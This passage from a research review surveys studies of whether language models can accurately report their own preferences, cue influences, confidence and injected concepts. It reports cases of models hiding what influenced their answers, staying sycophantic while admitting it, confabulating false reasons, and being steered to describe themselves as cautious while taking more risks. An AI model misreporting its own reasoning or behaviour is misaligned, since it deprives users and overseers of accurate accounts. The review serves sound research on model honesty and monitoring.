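The gain carried over to 100 new characters with no planted preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The final correlations of about 0.7 are not far below the best human result for choices between homes. But the evidence for self-knowledge is weaker here, because a stranger could guess many of these preferences. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for instance that a dislike of noise calls for a negative number. Correcting a sign can greatly raise a correlation, as Report B shows. Training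 a second model on the same reports and asking it to guess GPT-4o's weights would show how much of the gain was specific to GPT-4o.

Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that they studied only choices between options with several attributes.

### Predictions by the model and by an outsider

The claim that a model predicts itself better than another model trained on its behaviour comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They trained both Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on records of Llama's behaviour, then had each predict how Llama would respond to new tasks. The questions were about hypothetical prompts, such as whether Llama's output would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also did the reverse, with GPT-4o's behaviour as the target.

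| | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B's behaviour | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's behaviour | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%, even though it had learned to predict itself from records of the old behaviour.

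The model had no such advantage in predicting whether it would give in to sycophancy. Its self-predictions were right 74.5% of the time, and the other model's predictions were right 76.5% of the time. Self-prediction also failed for long outputs and did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge.

Later work has questioned what the advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that another model may do worse simply because it differs in its training data and in what it learns easily. A stricter test compares a model with another that has nearly identical knowledge. Without any fine-tuning, models failed this test on questions about grammar and word prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the temperature at which they had generated a text, and they did no better than chance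 or than other models.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder and colleagues found privileged access but doubt that it amounts to introspection. A model could compute its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then report a feature of that answer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is known as self-simulation. Self-simulation uses information that an outsider lacks, but it reveals only what the model would answer, not why. A model could correctly predict that it will recommend a salary of $90,000 without knowing that an anchor had raised the figure. To detect the anchor's effect by simulation, it would also have to simulate the answer it would give without the anchor, and Christian and Mazor found that models did this badly.

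Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model could then say what its first or second word was likely to be, though its training had never included such a question. Correct self-prediction may therefore need little extra machinery. The researchers think that learning an answer also teaches a model how to answer questions about that answer, and that this explains models' present introspective abilities.

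Some evidence supports a real advantage for a model's own explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found one even in the Gemma 3 family, which has no separate reasoning trace for the explanations to draw on. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found no advantage once an outsider had trained on the same records.

The most striking support comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained models to say whether and how their answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. This training can change the behaviour being predicted, so they looked at cases where the training answers no longer described the trained model's behaviour. The model's explanations matched its current behaviour rather than the training answers in 79% of these cases for hints in exam questions, 82% for judgements of a user's conduct and 63% for refusals.

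Guo and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that were correct for Llama-3.1-8B, while keeping its behaviour close to the original Qwen's. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy fell from 88% when trained on its own explanations to 69%. A model that had only memorised its training answers would have described Llama better.

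They also planted new behaviour by teaching a model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions with hints, without giving it any explanations for those questions. The model correctly explained the hint's effect 90.5% of the time, whereas a model that had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour. Self-simulation could account for all of these results, but they show that training can tie a model's reports to its current behaviour.

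### Reasoning traces that admit an influence

Models' explanations often leave out what changed their answers, and two groups have tried to correct this through training. Hase and Potts (2026) focused on the reasoning trace in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a question with two possible answers, and recorded the model's answers with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the trace and the answer given with the cue, then predicted the first model's answer without the cue.

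If the simulator predicted correctly, the trace became a good training example. If not, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite the trace, openly stating the cue's influence, so that the simulator would predict correctly. Training then favoured the rewritten trace over the original. Claiming influence from a cue that had no effect would also lead to wrong predictions, so the model could not do well by admitting influence every time.

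To score the result, Hase and Potts combined recall, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected, with the false-alarm rate:

G = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120B by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four datasets. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those figures imply a gain of at least 57 points, more than the largest gain in the article, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear, but it was certainly large. Accuracy on the questions themselves fell by only a point or two.

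In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggests that it was not. Before training, the model agreed and argued that the offence was minor. After training, the model was more candid about its sycophancy but still sycophantic. It argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and still answered that it was not.

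Instructions achieved much less than training. With the best prompt, which described the test, Qwen3-235B still scored 25 points below its trained version. Training also worked with six cues the models had not seen before, and a smaller model trained on one set of exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets.

The gains were much smaller for cues that argued against an answer, such as a hidden note marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53 to 57 on these cues, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 on cues that favoured an answer. Hase and Potts also trained models on general changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the rise came from more consistent answers rather than more informative traces. They saw no transfer between the two kinds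 of training.

### A final line that names what mattered

Users often see only the final answer, so Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained the final answer instead. Every answer had to end with a line stating what supplied information it relied on, or "none". To check this line, they collected four blinded answers by rerunning the model without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer that the information suggested and at most one blinded answer matched it. They counted it as not influential if the model had originally given a different answer or if at least three blinded answers matched the suggested one. They dropped the cases in between.

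The main score, balanced accuracy, is 1 minus the average of two error rates: omissions, where the line leaves out an influential suggestion, and false alarms, where it names one that made no difference. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10% of the influential suggestions and GPT-6.1 Sol named 17%. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

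For training, Zhou and colleagues kept each model's own reasoning and answer and replaced only the last line with the correct one. The table gives results for user suggestions.

| | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
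| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

With the correct lines shuffled between examples, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format. Training the same model to admit influence in its reasoning trace brought the trace's score to 0.74 but left the final line's score at 0.50. That experiment used a simpler method than Hase and Potts did, but it shows that a model can admit influence in its trace without admitting it to the user.

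These scores are less impressive given that a rule requiring no self-knowledge, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, would score between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does well because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it has influenced them. A harder test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, so the rule treats them all alike and is useless. On this test, training raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.64 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. After training, the models could distinguish some of the answers caused by the user's suggestion from those they would have given anyway.

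How far the skill transferred depended on the training examples. The next table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B. The full training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers.

| Source of the information | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
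| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User's claimed expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on one source made the model worse at reporting some others, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. Even the full training barely helped with notes in the system prompt. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the unfamiliar sources, the gain shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 for question metadata and from 0.11 to 0.08 for claimed expertise.

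Better reporting again left the behaviour almost unchanged. A wrong suggestion turned Qwen3-8B's correct answers into wrong ones in 19% of cases before training and 18% afterwards. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the alternative of training behaviour to fit the description, so that a model that says it ignores users' opinions learns to ignore them. They warn that training for consistency alone can produce bland, overcautious answers that never contradict each other.

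### Planted tendencies and ordinary biases

Experiments with planted tendencies show that a model can learn a behaviour and become able to report it without seeing a description of it. It is much less certain whether this happens with biases absorbed in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar examples pushes a model in one direction, and in experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues a single vector could reproduce the effect. An ordinary bias may not have such a simple form. For example, gpt-oss-120B's anchoring depended on the kind of question.

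Methods that work on planted material have also done worse elsewhere. Hase and Potts's method gained about 35 points on planted cues but 2 on general changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a network's activations. The tools had helped auditors find planted quirks, but none helped to predict behaviour that had arisen naturally. These tools are for outside investigators and don't rely on self-reports, but their failure suggests that planted tendencies are unusually easy to find.

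Training on natural behaviour looks more promising. Karvonen and colleagues had an investigator model search replies to ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Models trained on thousands of such experiments became better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, both in new cases and with planted hints. Guo and colleagues also found that a model's explanations continued to match its behaviour when other training, such as on empathetic dialogue, changed how sycophantic it was.

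However, these studies mostly concern large effects. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, while the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring and lending averaged 3.4 points. Labels based on four blinded answers would be unreliable for biases that small. If an applicant has a 50% chance of approval whether or not the application mentions religion, there is about a 16% chance (0.5 × 5/16) that the model approves the original application but approves the blinded version at most once in four answers. Training on such a case would teach the model to report an influence that did not exist.

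Plunkett and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because it estimates each weight from many decisions. One of the five attributes could be an irrelevant detail, such as an applicant's religion or an arbitrary number, and its fitted weight would then measure the bias directly. None of these researchers has tried this, or planted anchoring, framing or escalation of commitment. Blandfort and Pawar made the closest attempt with natural tendencies, but their training on models' own rates of answering "yes" did not reliably carry over to sycophancy.

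## Measurements inside the network

Most of the experiments so far compare what a model writes about itself with what it decides. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce both. An accurate self-report may come from the same internal signal as the behaviour it describes, or it may repeat something from the training text that happens to be true. If the behaviour changes, there is reason to expect the report to stay accurate only in the first case.

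### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, from which the next layer computes its own. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some quantity y from this list:

y = w(1) × h(1) + w(2) × h(2) + … + b

Here h(1), h(2) and so on are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit cases where they already know y, such as whether the model's answer was right, and then test the probe on new cases. If the probe predicts y well on the new cases, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

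Steering tests for use. Researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activations, as in the *CogBias* experiments, and see whether the output changes. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations, and so are the weights of a probe. Researchers can therefore compare any two of them by their cosine:

cos(v, w) = Σ v(i) × w(i) / (|v| × |w|)

where |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 if v and w point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles.

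### Reported and actual risk-taking

A model may answer a questionnaire cautiously but choose boldly in a game because of something inside the network, or only because the two prompts differ. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by adding the same direction to the activations in both settings. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered two questionnaires or played two games, always in separate conversations. One questionnaire covers the Big Five traits, and the other asks directly about risky activities. One game is the card game from the earlier questionnaire studies, and in the other the model chooses how far to pump up a balloon.

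The researchers built their directions from four kinds of material. Three were texts: instructions for the game ("Flip as many cards as possible"), descriptions of people who take risks, and Big Five profiles that never mention risk. The fourth was the model's own play. They compared its activations in situations where it tended to take more risk, such as card layouts on which it turned over many cards, with its activations in situations where it tended to take less.

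The table gives the median effect of each kind of direction, measured in standard deviations of the effects that random directions had. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
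| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions of people changed only how the models described themselves, while directions from the models' own choices changed only how they played. Directions from the game instructions changed both, but much of their effect on play seems to have come from cues about quantity, such as "as many as possible". When the researchers removed twelve surface cues from these directions, 32% of the effect on play remained, compared with 74% for directions from the models' own choices. However, taking a risk in this game means turning over many cards, so removing cues about large quantities may also have removed part of the real policy.

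To find out how far the directions overlap, Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each direction v the part that lies along another direction q, which has length 1:

v′ = v − (Σ v(i) × q(i)) × q

If two directions have a cosine of 0.2, removing the part of one that lies along the other leaves √(1 − 0.2²), or 98%, of its length. Directions that changed game play kept 92% to 97% of their effect after the researchers removed the part they shared with the self-report directions. In the reverse test, the game instructions kept their whole effect on self-reports. The two kinds of direction are therefore almost independent at the point where the researchers add them.

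The researchers then combined a direction B that changed behaviour with a direction S that changed self-reports:

v = (1 − β) × B + s × β × S

They varied β from 0.3 to 0.7, set s to +1 or −1, and rescaled the result. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

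This is roughly the result to expect if the two are nearly independent, so the exceptions are more informative. Opposite movements were harder to produce when B alone also moved the self-report slightly in the matching direction, which suggests a weak natural link between the two.

Steering shows that self-reports and behaviour can differ, but not that they normally do. If steering changes a model's self-reports but not its behaviour, the self-reports may still be accurate when the model isn't steered. Steering with the directions built from the models' own choices gives stronger evidence against self-reports, because it changes behaviour while the self-reports barely change.

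But those directions kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game. A model presumably turns over more cards on safer layouts, so the directions may just represent that a layout is safe. If so, there would be no reason to expect a different result from a general questionnaire about risk.

### Internal signals of accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for two signals inside three open models of similar size: how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, measured as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts, and the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. The weights of the accuracy and confidence probes were almost at right angles, with a cosine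 below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but does not use it when stating its confidence.

Right angles alone don't show that two signals are separate. Suppose two of the activations are always equal, and two probes each use only one of them, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is 0, yet they always give the same prediction. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them nearly as far apart as random sets. Angles between sets have the same limitation, because whether two probes agree also depends on how the activations vary together across questions.

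The relation between the signals changed with the prompt. To measure this, Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights. The directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. However, the second prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't be the cause. The request to solve the problem must have been enough to change the relation.

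Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects what a model says. Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65%. Adding the direction raised the average to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Miao and Ungar then built a correction procedure that uses a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question and steers the stated confidence towards that estimate.

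| Calibration error, in percentage points | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

A developer could use this procedure, but it is not evidence that the models can assess themselves, because the probe supplied the estimate and the steering made the model state it. The program could have shown the probe's estimate to the user directly. The probe may also have picked up the shared scale of difficulty that Moran and Whiting describe, instead of anything specific to the model.

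### Information that a model does not act on

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) added actions to the comparison. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B played three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, a model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who played A with a fixed probability. Probes estimated the hidden facts from the model's activations just before it acted, and the researchers also asked the model for its own estimates.

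The probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five comparisons. Probes have an advantage because they are trained on the correct answers, so the researchers gave the same training to a formula whose only input was the raw record of the game. The formula came close to the probe in estimating how often the opponent played A, which requires little more than counting. On harder quantities the formula stayed near chance, so the network itself must have done some of the inference.

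If b(j) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays j, and u(a, j) is what the model earns by playing a against j, the best action is the one with the highest

Σ b(j) × u(a, j)

Acting on the probe's estimates in this way would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of the simple games. When Sobotka and colleagues steered a model towards a different estimate, its choices shifted as they expected in only about 70% of trials (chance is 50%). Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the choices much more but did not reliably increase the winnings.

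The models lost some winnings for reasons other than failing to use their beliefs about the opponent. In the researchers' sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If payoffs are random and independent, one action dominates like this in half of all such games. A model that chooses the other action has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about its opponent. The models also tended to favour one action letter, which is itself a behavioural bias. Even an accurate statement of what a model expects from its opponent is therefore a poor guide to what the model will do.

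### Injected concepts

A probe lets an outsider read a model's activations, but it doesn't show whether the model can report on them itself. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test of this in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes how Lindsey made a direction for each of 50 words by recording the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Only some trials included an injection.

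Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The publicly released Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Claude reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The same injections did not make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

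Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. The state must affect the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", rather than an impulse to say "love". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show that models meet this last condition.

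In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Claude's answer did depend on an earlier internal state, but its explanation was false.

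### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Accurate reports cannot show that a model meets the second condition. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could be highly reliable, but it would only be reacting to a number.

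Singh and colleagues first re-examined two studies that had asked models to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one study, the labels divided sentences about right and wrong conduct into two groups, and the model had to work out the grouping from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. In one version of the test, the classifier did at least as well as the model. In another version, they replaced the meaningful direction behind the labels with an arbitrary one, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

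The second study used prompts containing a false claim that contradicted what the model knew, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model chose one of three labels to predict how strongly its own activations supported the known fact and the false claim. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right in 42% to 54% of cases, while a classifier that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right in 50% to 57%. The models therefore failed to show privileged access to their own activations, and the generic-subject control revealed similar failures in self-prediction.

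Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text does not reveal the injection. Singh and colleagues repeated Lindsey's test on open models and added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. When the only permitted answers were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. This result is a weak objection by itself, because neither answer described the trial well.

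Singh and colleagues then allowed a third answer, that the model had been manipulated through its prompt. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual but not that someone has changed their activations. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack introspection. They point out that even a system that does monitor itself might be unable to identify where a thought came from.

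### Later results and Shiller's review

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspective access, even if it is a form of anomaly detection. They tested whether a model shown ten labelled tokens could identify which one had received an injection, or answer "none" if there was no injection. A general sense that something is wrong is not enough to locate the injection. Across six ways of labelling the tokens, average accuracy was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing a position. Accuracy was below chance when the injections were random directions of the same size.

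These are best-case figures, because the researchers tuned the injections for accuracy and kept the 300 concepts that worked best. With one set of labels, Llama also reported an injection in 87% of trials that had none. But Zou and colleagues traced the reports to particular attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. One group of heads affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it names. Singh and colleagues ask for this kind of internal evidence, though it does not settle whether the heads represent anything about the model's own states.

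Researchers also disagree about whether models can tell what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) reports partial identification in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied the injections in its answers, but its activations contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. The recovered concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with a maximum of 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for nine equally likely concepts.

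Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of this research, reruns existing tests on a wide range of models and checks how well explanations other than introspection account for the results. A "no" in these tests doesn't always mean the model detected nothing, because it may deny having mental states based on how it sees itself as an AI. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other explanations can account for much of the apparent success, which weakens the case for introspection in general.

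This conclusion may not extend to the strongest models. Injecting a concept requires access to the activations, which outsiders do not have for the leading companies' best systems. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, also did best, so failures in smaller open models are weak evidence about the two Opus models. Shiller accepts that outsiders cannot test the most plausible candidates for introspection, but argues that researchers with access now have to show that their models are different. The results for Llama 3.1 70B support Shiller's argument. Singh and colleagues note that its results on the two-answer test would suggest much stronger introspection than Claude's, yet it failed once a third answer was available.

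### From a detected concept to the pull of an anchor

A model that passed all these tests might still be unable to report accurately how strongly an anchor shifts its answers. An injected direction disturbs the network's normal processing, but an anchor, such as a statement that a wheel stopped on 65, is ordinary text. The network processes it as usual, so a mechanism for detecting anomalies would have nothing to detect.

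Noticing that a number is present also doesn't reveal how much influence it has. For example, gpt-oss-120B anchored on invented quantities but not on general-knowledge questions. It could correctly report "I am thinking about that number" in both cases, so the report would not show whether the number had influenced its answer.

The anchor's pull is the difference between the model's answer and its blinded answer, the one it would give without seeing the anchor. The network has calculated only the answer it gave. Its activations may contain the anchor, the estimate and a signal of confidence but nothing that corresponds to the blinded answer, which models are also bad at simulating. Even a correct figure for the pull on one question would not be enough to determine how prone the model is to anchoring in general.
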